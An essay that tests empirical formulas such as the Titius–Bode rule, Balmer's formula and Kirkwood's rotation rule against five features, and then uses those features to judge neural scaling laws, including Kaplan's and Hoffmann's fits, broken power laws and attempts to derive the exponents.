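John Stuart Mill gave a general account of this problem in Book III of *A System of Logic* (1843). He defined an empirical law as a regularity that observation has established but that scientists hesitate to apply to very different cases, because they can't see why it holds. He assumed that it follows from something deeper, which may include both the laws of the causes at work and their "collocation", meaning which causes are present, in what proportions and in what positions. Mill thought that no law governs collocations.

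Mill's example of an unexplained regularity was that coal always lies on certain kinds of rock. Geologists can confirm this any number of times on Earth and still have no grounds to expect it on another planet, where the layers might have formed in a different order. Mill concluded that such a regularity can be relied on only in the times, places and circumstances in which people have tested it. Extending the Titius–Bode rule from Uranus to the next planet went beyond the conditions in which it had been tested.

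Mill also saw that an accidental arrangement can look orderly. In a kaleidoscope, bits of coloured glass fall at random and the mirrors turn them into a regular pattern. Similarly, Hayes and Tremaine generated random planetary systems, and many of the stable ones fitted a rule of the Titius–Bode type.

Wigner sharpened Mill's distinction. He described the laws of nature as conditional statements that predict some future events if we know enough about the present. Classical mechanics gives the accelerations of bodies from their positions, but it doesn't specify the initial conditions, that is, which bodies exist, where they are now and how fast they are moving.

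Kepler's third law is conditional. If a body orbits the Sun at a distance of *a* astronomical units, its period is *a*^(3/2) years. The Titius–Bode rule instead predicts the distances at which planets exist. Newton's theory implies Kepler's law regardless of how the Solar System formed, but it doesn't imply the Titius–Bode rule.

### Whether Kepler could have known

A serious objection to using this distinction as a guide is that Kepler could not have known that planetary distances belonged with the initial conditions. He had devised the nested solids to explain them. Sheynin argues in *Randomness and Determinism* that Kepler did leave room for chance elsewhere, because he looked for divine design in the planetary system but had to attribute the elongation of the orbits to randomness. Newton later connected the elongation to the planets' velocities, which his theory leaves open.

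Wigner's own history supports the objection. In his 1963 Nobel lecture, quoted in Kiefer's *On the Concept of Law in Physics* (2014), he called the clear separation of laws from initial conditions the "surprising discovery of Newton's age". If he was right, Kepler could hardly have used it in 1619. In an extract reprinted in Wigner's *Classic texts* (2009), he also describes the separation as an "artifice" by which people attribute the world's complexity to something accidental so that simple laws remain.

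Mill also conceded that as long as a regularity is unexplained, we can't tell whether it depends on laws alone or also on a collocation, meaning a particular arrangement of causes. He even thought that Kepler's laws depended partly on a collocation, because with a different balance between the Sun's attraction and a planet's original motion, the planet would have left on a parabola or hyperbola and never returned. The third law still holds for every closed orbit around the Sun, whatever its size, so it depends on the arrangement far less than the Titius–Bode rule does, though the difference is one of degree.

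Form doesn't separate the vindicated formulas from the failed one either, since Balmer's formula and the Titius–Bode rule both assign positions to the numbered members of a series. In 1885 a sceptic could have said that no law was needed to explain the arrangement of the hydrogen lines. The best reply would have been that hydrogen has the same lines in a laboratory tube and in a white star, although their histories are completely different. A pattern that stays the same despite such different histories probably doesn't come from the initial conditions.

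Kepler had a chance to make a similar comparison after 1610 using Jupiter and its moons, a second system in which the third law's exponent held. The distances of neighbouring moons are in ratios of about 1.6, 1.6 and 1.8, and only the last is close to a ratio that any of his nested solids gives. This was a reason to trust the third law more than the solids, though it would not have proved that distances are accidental. Kepler could not tell which kind of formula he had just by looking at it, but he could have gathered evidence by trying it on another system. In practice, the fifth feature therefore depends heavily on transfer.

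### Support from theory and from other measurements

A derivation also gives people a new reason to believe a formula. In *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), Hempel wrote that a hypothesis can get support from its own confirmed consequences and also "from above", from a wider theory that implies it and has evidence of its own. Balmer's formula was one of his examples. Before 1913 its support came from measured spectral lines. After Bohr derived it, any evidence for Bohr's theory also supported the formula, even evidence unrelated to the Balmer lines.

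A deeper theory supports a formula only once someone has derived the formula from it, so this support can't help anyone guess whether a derivation will come. But Norton shows in detail that hydrogen's lines already supported one another before Bohr. Using his combination principle, Ritz had calculated the wave number of the first Paschen line by subtracting that of Hα from that of Hβ. The same relation gives the wave number of any one of these lines from the other two, so any two support the third. Because spectroscopists measured each line separately, this support isn't circular.

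The number of such relations grows quickly with the number of terms. If every line is the difference between two of N terms, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible lines, but only N − 1 are independent. Seven terms give 21 lines, and six independent ones determine the other 15. These checks don't require a formula for the terms, so they would work even if Balmer's squares were wrong. By 1908 Paschen had measured two infrared hydrogen lines that could be checked this way, and both agreed.

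The Titius–Bode rule also connects its members, because it makes each gap between orbits from Venus outwards twice the one before. Using modern distances and counting Ceres, the ratios of successive gaps as far as Uranus are 1.9, 2.4, 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2. These are close to 2, but the measured distances were good enough to show that they are not equal to it. The next ratio, with Neptune, is 1.1. In hydrogen, by contrast, Ångström's visible lines give the first Paschen line to within about 1 part in 6,000.

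Norton doesn't think mutual support was enough to establish the combination principle for lines nobody had seen, and he finds no fact that justified extending it to them before 1913. He rejects simplicity as a justification because nobody has a precise enough notion of it or a reason why simple formulas should be true. He finds it plausible that a formula so simple could succeed so widely only as part of some larger regularity, but physicists in 1908 would have had to assume that regularity without knowing what it was. His argument seems right, and it applies to all five features. They could give physicists reason to expect that a formula would later be derived, but they could not justify the formula as a derivation would.

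### Kirkwood's analogy of 1849

A fairer test of these features is to apply them to a formula that wasn't used to choose them. One such formula is Kirkwood's rule for how fast the planets rotate, which American astronomers announced in 1849. Kirkwood, then the principal of a small academy in Pennsylvania, had searched on and off for about ten years for a counterpart to Kepler's third law that covered the length of a planet's day instead of its year.

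His formula uses the points where the pulls of neighbouring planets balance. When three successive planets are in line, one such point lies between the middle planet and its inner neighbour, and another lies between the middle planet and its outer neighbour. Kirkwood called the distance between these two points the diameter of the middle planet's sphere of attraction, D. If n is the number of times the planet rotates during one orbit, the rule is

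n² ∝ D³

which looks very much like the third law. American Scientist's *The American Kepler* (1999) recounts the reception. The astronomer Sears Walker ranked the discovery with Kepler's harmonies. Peirce, who had called the discovery of Neptune a happy accident, thought no other discovery since Kepler's time had come so close to the character of his laws. A graph of Walker's published figures shows the planets almost exactly on the line n = 1,000·D^1.5.

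The fit was an illusion because only the Earth and Saturn provided solid data, and a power law with two free constants can pass through any two points. A planet needs a neighbour on each side to have a value of D, which excludes Mercury and Neptune. Mars and Jupiter were also excluded because only asteroids were known between them. Of the remaining four planets, nobody had measured Uranus's rotation, and the figure of about one day for Venus was little more than a guess.

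Walker first fitted the rule to Venus, the Earth and Saturn, then worked backwards to calculate the distance and mass of a lost planet that many astronomers believed had broken up into the asteroids. He gave its distance as 2.908511 AU and its mass as 0.262290 of the Earth's. He could use these two numbers to make both Mars and Jupiter fit the rule, so neither planet was a real check on it. He also adjusted the masses of three other planets.

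The table shows how well the rule works with modern masses and distances. It uses the constant Kirkwood calculated from Saturn in 1864, n = 985·D^1.5.

| Planet | D (AU) | Rotation period from the rule | Measured rotation period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.40 | 21.8 hours | 243 days, backwards |
| Earth | 0.54 | 22.4 hours | 23.9 hours |
| Saturn | 8.47 | 10.6 hours | 10.6 hours |
| Uranus | 7.93 | 33.5 hours | 17.2 hours |

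The rule's novel prediction was the length of Uranus's day. Kirkwood wrote in 1864 that his formula made it the longest of any planet's, and that astronomers had expected better telescopes to settle the matter soon, but the question was still open. He argued that Uranus must rotate slowly, because several good observers had failed to detect the flattening that a fast rotation would cause. In fact, its day is shorter than the Earth's.

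The five features would have given reason to doubt Kirkwood's formula long before anyone measured Uranus's day. It had as many free constants as solid data points, even before counting the lost planet. Its small residuals came from adjusting the data. It had no confirmed novel prediction, and it depended on where a planet's neighbours happened to be. It also didn't transfer to moons, which typically rotate once per orbit whatever the distance to their neighbours. Kirkwood explained this by supposing that the moons had solidified too early to speed up.

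Kirkwood did try to support the rule with theory. He started from Laplace's idea that the planets had condensed from rings shed by a shrinking cloud of gas, and argued that a planet's rotation should depend on D. But he admitted that he had found the form of the relation by trial. Laplace's idea could accommodate many other relations, so it provided little support for Kirkwood's.

### Kirkwood's distances and Kirkwood's gaps

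In the same 1864 paper, Kirkwood proposed a replacement for the Titius–Bode rule. He grouped the planets in pairs, such as Neptune with Uranus and Saturn with Jupiter, and took a kind of average distance for each pair. He proposed that the gaps between these averages shrink by a constant factor. He knew three of the first four averages and used them to calculate the factor and the missing average. Because he had two equations and two unknowns, his exact answer was no test of the rule. The only check was Mercury, whose distance came out about 4 per cent too large.

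For Saturn's moons, he added two unseen bodies and reported that the series matched all eight known distances with "perfect accuracy". The two additions left no data to check the formula against. The shrinking factor was 2.39 for Saturn's moons and 3.34 for the planets, with no explanation for the difference, and Jupiter's moons showed no clear sign of pairs. The formula fails the tests of free constants and transfer, and astronomers no longer use it.

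Kirkwood did much better in 1866, when he examined the 80 or 90 asteroids then known and noticed that almost none had a period equal to a simple fraction of Jupiter's. One gap is at a third of Jupiter's period, about 2.5 AU from the Sun. An asteroid there would repeatedly meet Jupiter in the same part of its orbit, and Kirkwood realised that these regular pulls would remove it. According to American Scientist, he explained the main gap in Saturn's rings the same way. Particles there would orbit in nearly half the time that the moon Mimas takes.

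The Kirkwood gaps fit the fifth feature poorly, because they are a real pattern in how asteroids are arranged. Kirkwood had a mechanism from the start, so the gaps are not a purely empirical regularity, but they still show that the distinction between behaviour and arrangement is too crude. Jupiter clears the gaps wherever the asteroids began, so the pattern depends little on initial conditions. A better criterion is whether a pattern is independent of how its particular system started. The loose geometric spacing of planets may meet this criterion to some extent, but Titius's exact doubling does not.

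### Hindsight and forgotten formulas

Choosing features after learning which formulas succeeded is open to the same criticism as choosing a formula after seeing the data. With only three cases, an irrelevant feature could separate the successes from the failure by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each formula had a given feature, there would be a 1 in 8 chance that the two vindicated formulas had it and the failed one lacked it. Among sixteen such features, we would expect two to separate the cases this way.

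Kirkwood's two failed formulas help test which features matter, and so do Kepler's nested solids, which fail on residuals and transfer. But these are not blind tests, because anyone who looks them up today knows that they failed, and there are too few of them to weight each feature reliably. The evidence is strongest for transfer and for checking residuals against the known measurement error, because there are good reasons to expect both to matter even without these cases.

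Some astronomers raised the right objections in advance, so the warning signs could be seen without hindsight. Gauss complained in 1802, more than forty years before Neptune was discovered, that the Titius–Bode rule broke down between Mercury and Venus. Heinrich Schumacher, the editor who published Walker's letter on Kirkwood's rule, added a note inviting readers to judge how much of it was fact and how much hypothesis. Both relied on information available to everyone. But Peirce had the same information and was impressed, so the signs were also easy to ignore.

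A harder problem is that people remember the successes. Textbooks are full of formulas that theory later explained, while Kirkwood's rotation rule is almost forgotten, although leading astronomers had compared him with Kepler. Students still learn his name because of the gaps he found in the asteroid belt. His contemporary Stephen Alexander wrote a long treatise on similar patterns, *Statement and Exposition of Certain Harmonies of the Solar System*, and its table of contents includes an entry on the reasons for missing terms in the series of distances.

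Even Kepler's reputation for finding laws depends on which of his results were later selected. Gingerich points out that Kepler never called his three results laws, and that nobody set them apart as a group until the French astronomer Lalande did so in 1774, long after Newton had derived them. Lalande's list omits Kepler's nested solids, his musical harmonies and his rule for the planets' densities.

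We can't estimate a success rate from the famous examples because they leave out forgotten formulas. If many formulas had tiny residuals and transferred well but still came to nothing, those features would be weaker evidence than they seem here. To find out, a historian would need to collect every formula that scientists proposed in some field over a fixed period, score each on the evidence available at the time, and only then look up what became of it.

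## How neural scaling laws do on the same tests

Simon and colleagues base their prediction of a scientific theory of neural networks partly on a list of successful physical laws. We can also check neural scaling laws directly for the five features that helped with the older formulas.

### The argument from precedent

Simon and colleagues note that scientists found many physical laws as empirical regularities and explained them only later, and that research on neural networks has begun to produce regularities too, including the scaling laws. They conclude from this only that the field will probably keep finding empirical laws as it matures.

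They argue separately that the laws will be explained. Besides the predictability of the test loss, they point to resemblances between the field and physics. The field has simple cases that researchers can solve exactly, limits such as infinitely wide networks that simplify the mathematics, and behaviour that recurs in very different systems. Extrapolating from these resemblances, they expect a theory that derives the test loss, among other things, from first principles.

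Their list contains only successes. An astronomer in 1849 could have drawn up a similar list, added Kirkwood's rotation rule, and wrongly concluded that someone would soon derive it.

Researchers have already explained some regularities of neural networks that they first found by experiment. One concerns how the curvature of the loss changes during training. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the steps. When each step uses all the training data, the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction typically rises and then stays near 2/η.

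A short calculation explains the threshold 2/η. Suppose that the loss along some direction is s·x²/2, where s is the curvature and x is the distance from the minimum. One training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηs)·x. This brings x closer to the minimum if s is below 2/η, but above that threshold each step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. With η = 0.1, the threshold is s = 20. Later work showed that these growing swings push the parameters towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises to the threshold in realistic networks, so the derivation explains only part of the pattern.

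A second example is a quantity that stays constant while very simple networks train. It seemed to be a curiosity until researchers derived it from a symmetry of the network. They then used other symmetries to find similar constants in more realistic networks.

These cases make the argument more plausible because they come from the same field as the scaling laws. But they are selected successes, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most large-scale measurements of a network follow no simple, general law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

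They also point out that researchers know the rule that changes the parameters during training and can record every value, which Kepler could not do for the planets. This makes experiments easy, but it doesn't guarantee a simple derivation. Astronomers know the law of gravitation, and the planets' distances follow from it and from how the Solar System began, yet nobody can derive Titius's doubling.

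### Laws or observed trends

Some writers avoid treating scaling laws as laws in the physicist's sense. A short definition by riley and plex on the Alignment Forum calls them an "observed trend". Phillip Isola introduced them to students at MIT in 2024 as recent empirical results that might not hold up. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts them with physical laws, which are supported by centuries of precise experiments. It adds that the exponents need not be universal, and that the power-law form may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

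The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" and warns that they may break down beyond the tested range. It also says that they have held over six orders of magnitude of model size, and takes this as a sign that they reflect something fundamental about how networks learn.

Neural scaling laws are observed trends, but so was Kepler's third law in 1619, so the label isn't much of a criticism. Their range of six orders of magnitude is less impressive than it sounds, because the loss changes little over that range, which leaves more room for other curves to fit. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a power law to the losses of language models and found an exponent of 0.076 for model size. With that exponent, a network a million times larger has a loss only 2.9 times smaller. The distances of Kepler's planets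 varied by a factor of only about 25, but their periods varied by a factor of 122.

### Hoffmann's formula and its five constants

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments in the training text. The formula adds a second reducible part, for data, to the general scaling law. Its free constants are E, A, B, α and β.

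Five constants for hundreds of networks is a good ratio, much better than two constants for six planets. But the values of the constants turned out to be uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered about 240 of the measurements from a graph in Hoffmann's paper and refitted the formula. The table compares the two sets of published constants and the losses and best network sizes calculated from them.

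| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Loss with 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with 1 trillion parameters, 100 trillion tokens | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| Best size for the computation used in the middle case | 32 billion parameters | 73 billion parameters |

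The two versions' predicted losses differ by only about 2 per cent for the first two networks, although one value of B is five times the other. A larger B can offset a larger β over a limited range, and so can a change in E. The difference grows to about 5 per cent for the largest network, where Hoffmann's constants give a loss of 1.77. With Besiroglu's constants, no network could reach that loss, because the irreducible loss is 1.82.

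The disagreement came from the fitting, not the formula. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, and rounding the exponents for publication made the match worse. Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed that the published uncertainties were implausibly small, since such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to catch if researchers don't publish their data and methods. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling, found that 45 fitted a power law but most left out details needed to reproduce the result. By comparison, Balmer printed Ångström's four wavelengths next to his formula, so anyone could check it by hand.

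Even with well-fitted constants, Hoffmann's formula has errors too large to be noise. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted several formulas to some of Hoffmann's measurements and used each formula to predict the rest. The typical error on the held-out losses was 1.7 per cent for Hoffmann's formula and 0.4 per cent for a more flexible one. Since another smooth curve could remove most of the error, most of it must be systematic.

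Scaling laws therefore do well on the number of constants but not so well on the residuals. A systematic error of 1.7 per cent is a reason to doubt that the scaling formula is exact. It does not rule out a later derivation, since Rydberg's formula for lithium also missed by more than the measurement error.

### Forecasts of the loss

Researchers can test a scaling law by fitting it to small networks and predicting the loss of a much larger one. OpenAI did this for its language model GPT-4, which it released in 2023. It fitted the formula L = a·C^b + c, where L is the loss and C is the computation used in training, to networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and reported that it closely matched GPT-4's final loss on a set of the company's own computer code.

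This was a novel prediction, and it could easily have failed. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.05 for computation, which means that using 10,000 times as much computation lowers the loss by about 37 per cent. If the curve had levelled off early, the loss would have been noticeably different. The main weakness is that OpenAI chose which forecast to publish. If a company made ten forecasts and published only the best one, the evidence would be much weaker.

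Later cases are less clear tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, improved on technical measures as the scaling laws implied. OpenAI still discontinued it, so a correct forecast of the loss doesn't guarantee a useful product. The 2026 tests by Caballero and colleagues cover many more cases than OpenAI's and compare rival formulas on the same data. However, those researchers already had the results they were predicting, which could have influenced how they designed their formula.

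In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate the claim that loss follows a power law from the claim that new abilities appear as loss falls. They consider the claim about loss falsifiable, because loss could stop falling as computation grows. They think the claim about abilities is unfalsifiable as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

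One version of the power-law claim puts the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35. Taken literally, it was already false in 2020, because Kaplan's exponents for network size, data and computation were all below 0.1. The form of the law has passed these tests, but with new constants fitted for each family of networks.

### How Hoffmann revised Kaplan's allocation

Scaling laws also predict how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. Here the laws of 2020 gave bad advice. Kaplan and colleagues had used the formula

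L = [(N₀/N)^(α/β) + D₀/D]^β

where N₀, D₀, α and β are free constants. It has one constant fewer than Hoffmann's formula because it assumes no irreducible loss. From their measurements, they concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as only C^0.27. With 100 times as much computation, a developer should then make the network 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much data.

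Under Hoffmann's formula, the best division follows in three steps:

1. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so C = 6ND. For a fixed C, raising N by 1 per cent means lowering D by about 1 per cent.
2. At the best division, a small change of this kind makes no difference to the loss, because the gain from one side cancels the loss from the other. This happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
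3. Combining the two equations gives N ∝ C^(β/(α + β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α + β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 1/2, so with 100 times as much computation, the network should be ten times larger and trained on ten times as much data. Besiroglu's constants give exponents of 0.51 for N and 0.49 for D. Hoffmann's constants give about 0.45 for N and 0.55 for D, but he and his colleagues also estimated the exponents in two ways that did not use the formula, and both gave values close to 1/2.

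The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* prints D ∝ N^0.74 next to Kaplan's formula, which makes Kaplan's advice look closer to Hoffmann's than it is. That relation describes how much data a network needs to avoid overfitting, or learning accidental details of its training examples. Kaplan's allocation of computation implies D ∝ N^0.37.

DeepMind tested the revised allocation by training a language model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using a similar amount of computation. By a rough calculation, Kaplan's formula and constants give a loss of 1.63 for Gopher and 1.69 for Chinchilla, so Gopher should be better. Hoffmann's give 1.99 and 1.94, so Chinchilla should be better. The formulas were fitted to different text, so their losses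 are not on the same scale, but the rankings are comparable. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on every collection of text in DeepMind's comparison.

This is stronger evidence for Hoffmann's formula than a correct forecast that both formulas would have made. Kaplan's formula clearly failed here, so we have to ask whether it failed in a similar way to the Titius–Bode rule at Neptune.

The disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws differs in the most important respect from the Titius–Bode rule's failure at Neptune, because it came from faults in procedure. Neptune really is at 30 AU, so measurement error cannot explain the rule's failure there. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's allocation of computation between network size and training data, and traced its difference from Hoffmann's to three faults. Kaplan's method left out the computation done by a network's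 last layer, which is a large share of the total in small networks. For small networks, it also raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training. Finally, it did not adjust other training settings to the size of the network. Correcting these faults brought the result into close agreement with Hoffmann's.

A better comparison is Tycho's value for how far the Sun is from the centre of the Earth's orbit. Kepler halved it, which improved the calculated positions of Mars without changing the shape he used for Mars's orbit. Similarly, Hoffmann changed the constants and details of Kaplan's formula but kept the idea that the loss falls as a power law in model size and data.

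The episode is still worrying because Kaplan's fits looked good. The errors were concentrated in the small networks that researchers use to make forecasts. Developers had already followed Kaplan's advice when they built much larger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues also blamed the learning rate, but for a different reason: Kaplan had not matched its gradual reduction to the length of each training run. Porian and colleagues found that this explanation was largely wrong, so Hoffmann's group had corrected the allocation without knowing exactly why it was wrong.

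### Exponents across tasks and networks

Kepler's exponent was the same for Jupiter's moons as for the planets, and Rydberg used one constant for every element he studied. The exponents of neural scaling laws vary much more. In a 2017 study of translation, language, images and speech, Joel Hestness and colleagues found exponents from 0.07 to 0.35. They varied the amount of training data, although Rushing and Gomez-Lavin present these as exponents for computation.

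*Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* reports much larger exponents for networks trained to estimate three physical quantities from simulated images of a magnetic material: the angle between two atomic layers and the strengths of two magnetic interactions, J and D. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the reducible loss at each exponent.

| Task | Exponent for data | Growth in data that halves the reducible loss |
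|---|---|---|
| Hestness's tasks, lowest | 0.07 | 20,000 times |
| Hestness's tasks, highest | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
| Language, Kaplan | 0.095 | 1,500 times |
| Language, Hoffmann | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Language, Besiroglu's constants | 0.37 | 6.7 times |
| Magnetic images, lowest | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| Magnetic images, highest | 2.3 | 1.4 times |

Some of this variation comes from how researchers define and fit the loss. The magnetic study used the squared error, which doubles the exponents. If it had used the size of the error instead, its exponents would have run from 0.4 to about 1.15.

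Kaplan's exponent for language is much smaller than Hoffmann's, largely because Kaplan assumed no irreducible loss. If part of the loss can never fall, the total falls proportionally more slowly than the reducible part. With Besiroglu's constants, the total loss of a very large network falls with a local exponent of 0.14 at 1 billion tokens and 0.06 at 20 billion. Kaplan's 0.095 lies between these values, so his exponent and Besiroglu's could describe much the same curve.

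The exponent varies within the magnetic study, and differences in definition don't explain this variation. For J, it rose from 0.8 to 1.8 as the researchers enlarged the network from about 80,000 to 10 million parameters, with each tenfold increase in size adding about 0.4. Two networks of other designs didn't follow this pattern, even though they were of similar size and did the same task.

Changing the design can also remove the regularity. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, the standard transformer, the design behind most language models, scales more consistently than its alternatives. One variant, Performer, scales inconsistently, and another, ALBERT, shows a negative trend. Networks that process graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, have no stable scaling law. Their training loss improves with more data, but their performance on their intended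 tasks goes up and down unpredictably.

On the other hand, some results for language carry over to networks of very different sizes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that transformers with only two layers, reading 100 tokens at a time, reproduce several of the main findings.

Neural scaling laws keep the same form in many settings, but their exponents usually change. The generalised Titius–Bode rule has the same weakness. The spectral formulas for different elements share Rydberg's constant, but nobody has found a constant that scaling laws share across tasks. Simon and colleagues also observe that the exponents don't seem to be simple fractions like Kepler's 3/2, so their values offer fewer clues to a derivation.

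### Learning in general or one dataset

Neural scaling laws are conditional, like Kepler's third law. They give the loss for a network of a given size trained on a given amount of data, but they don't predict how large a network anyone will build. On this test, they describe behaviour rather than an arrangement.

They also depend little on one kind of initial condition, the random values of a network's parameters before training. In the magnetic study, the researchers trained each network 20 times from different random values. The loss varied a good deal between runs for the smallest networks but much less for larger ones, and more data reduced the variation further.

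But the training data are an arrangement too, because a collection of text contains whatever people happened to write and someone happened to collect. If the exponent only describes that collection, it may tell us little about learning. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, defends this view. Millidge points out that researchers can easily construct artificial datasets that produce very different scaling laws. For purely random data with a bell-shaped distribution, for example, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) likewise traces the scaling of language models to the statistics of language.

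The data can't be the whole explanation, however. In the magnetic study, changing the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input, while keeping the same images, changed the exponent by up to 3 per cent for J and up to 28 per cent for D. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also found that the loss can follow a power law even when the correlations in the data do not, as happened in networks that learned random walks on graphs.

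The available evidence suggests that an exponent depends on the combination of data, network and training method. In Mill's terms, it depends on a collocation as well as on laws. This does not rule out deriving the exponent from a theory, since Kepler's constant also depends on the mass of the central body, and Newton's theory takes that mass into account. But the theory would have to include the relevant properties of the data, and researchers would need a way to measure those properties without first fitting the scaling law.

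### Broken power laws

A single power law sometimes fails even when the data and the network stay the same. In the magnetic study, the power law held best up to 28,672 training images. Beyond that, the loss for the angle began to fluctuate, probably because it had reached the numerical precision of the calculations, and the losses for J and D fell more slowly. The largest networks showed a clear power law only when the learning rate gradually decreased. With a fixed rate, their losses fluctuated widely as the amount of data grew.

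*How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* describes the error of vision transformers, which process images, as nearly flat at both very low and very high amounts of computation. Other networks temporarily get worse before they improve, a pattern known as double descent. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a 2023 paper, points out that many earlier formulas can't describe this pattern. Many also can't describe an S-shaped curve, in which a network makes little progress on a task such as arithmetic and then improves quickly.

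The paper's solution is to join several power laws smoothly. With one join, or break, and x standing for size, data or computation, the formula is equivalent to

y = a + b·x^(−c)·[1 + (x^g/d)^(1/|f|)]^(−f)

Well before the break, the part above the limit a falls with the exponent c. Well after it, the exponent is c + g if f is positive and c − g if f is negative. If c = 0.3 and g = 0.2, the exponent changes from 0.3 to 0.5 or 0.1. The constant d sets where the break occurs, and f also sets its sharpness.

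Caballero and colleagues extended this formula to cases where several quantities vary at once. Their unified formula adds separate terms for limits on performance, overfitting and badly chosen training settings. The table shows the number of free constants in different formulas.

| Formula | Quantities that vary | Free constants |
|---|---|---|
| Single power law with irreducible loss | 1 | 3 |
| Kaplan | 2 | 4 |
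| Hoffmann | 2 | 5 |
| Broken power law with one break | 1 | 6 |
| Broken power law with two breaks | 1 | 9 |
| Unified formula without breaks or terms for bad settings | 3 | up to 25 |

In the unified formula, each break adds five constants if its term combines all three quantities, and three if its term has only one quantity. Other researchers add constants for particular purposes. For example, a formula in the survey for mixing general and specialised training text has nine constants.

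Caballero and colleagues prove that, with enough breaks, the unified formula can approximate any smooth positive curve over a limited range as closely as one likes. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the formula is right. A loss that stopped falling would refute a single power law, but a supporter of the broken form could account for it by adding another break.

For this reason, Caballero and colleagues judge the formulas by how well they predict measurements left out of the fit. The unified formula gave the best predictions on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks. Neither Hoffmann's formula nor a version modified for repeated data was the best on any task. Among the language tasks, the gap was largest for a transformer trained with a constant learning rate, where Hoffmann's formula missed the loss by about 7 per cent and the unified formula by 0.8 per cent. The gaps were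 much larger on the image tasks, where the modified version missed by roughly 20 per cent or more and the unified formula by about 4 per cent at most.

Flexibility alone doesn't explain this success. The researchers also tested three simpler versions of their formula that can approximate the same range of curves if they have enough breaks. These usually extrapolated less well than the full formula, and sometimes worse than Hoffmann's. In one test with a recurrent network, which reads text in order while updating a running memory, Hoffmann's formula missed by about 5 per cent and one of the simpler versions by more than 26 per cent. The full formula's advantage seems to come from how it combines its terms. That is encouraging, because a formula with the right structure should extrapolate better, as Rydberg's did against Kayser and Runge's.

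The unified formula still can't accurately predict a break from measurements far from it. Caballero and colleagues tested it on networks learning to tell whether the number of ones in four hidden positions of a 40-digit binary input is odd or even. These networks make no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then improve. The formula predicted this improvement accurately when some of the fitted measurements lay close enough to the break. To find out whether noise was the only obstacle to predicting it from farther away, the researchers generated noise-free data from the fitted formula itself. They still could not extrapolate accurately past a break without measurements close to it. A developer who has seen only a straight line on logarithmic axes therefore can't rule out a break farther along, even with noise-free measurements and the right formula.

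## Attempts to derive the exponents of neural scaling laws

A theory of neural scaling laws might show where breaks will occur, as Newton's and Bohr's theories showed where the older formulas would fail. Most attempts focus on the exponent, because it determines how much a larger network or more data will help.

Some researchers attribute the exponent to the statistics of the training data, which would make it different for every collection of text. Others attribute it to how networks represent and learn things, which could make it the same for all large language models.

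### From the statistics of text to an exponent

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text. Their theory covers networks that have parameters and training time to spare, so that only the amount of data holds them back. The main idea is that more data lets a network make use of words further back in the text. The derivation has five steps:

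1. Some pairs of tokens occur n places apart more or less often than they would by chance. The strongest pattern among these pairs weakens with distance, roughly as n^(−β).
2. In a sample of D tokens, chance blurs the frequency of each pair by an amount proportional to 1/√D. The pattern at distance n stands out only if it is stronger than this blur, which requires an amount of data proportional to n^(2β).
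3. Turned around, this means that D tokens make the context usable up to a length proportional to D^(1/(2β)).
4. Even a perfect predictor that sees only the previous n tokens has some average loss, the conditional entropy of the next token. This falls towards a limit as n grows, and the gap shrinks as n^(−γ).
5. Replacing n with the usable length from step 3 makes the gap proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)). The exponent for data is therefore γ/(2β).

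The β here is different from the one in Hoffmann's formula, where β is the exponent for data itself.

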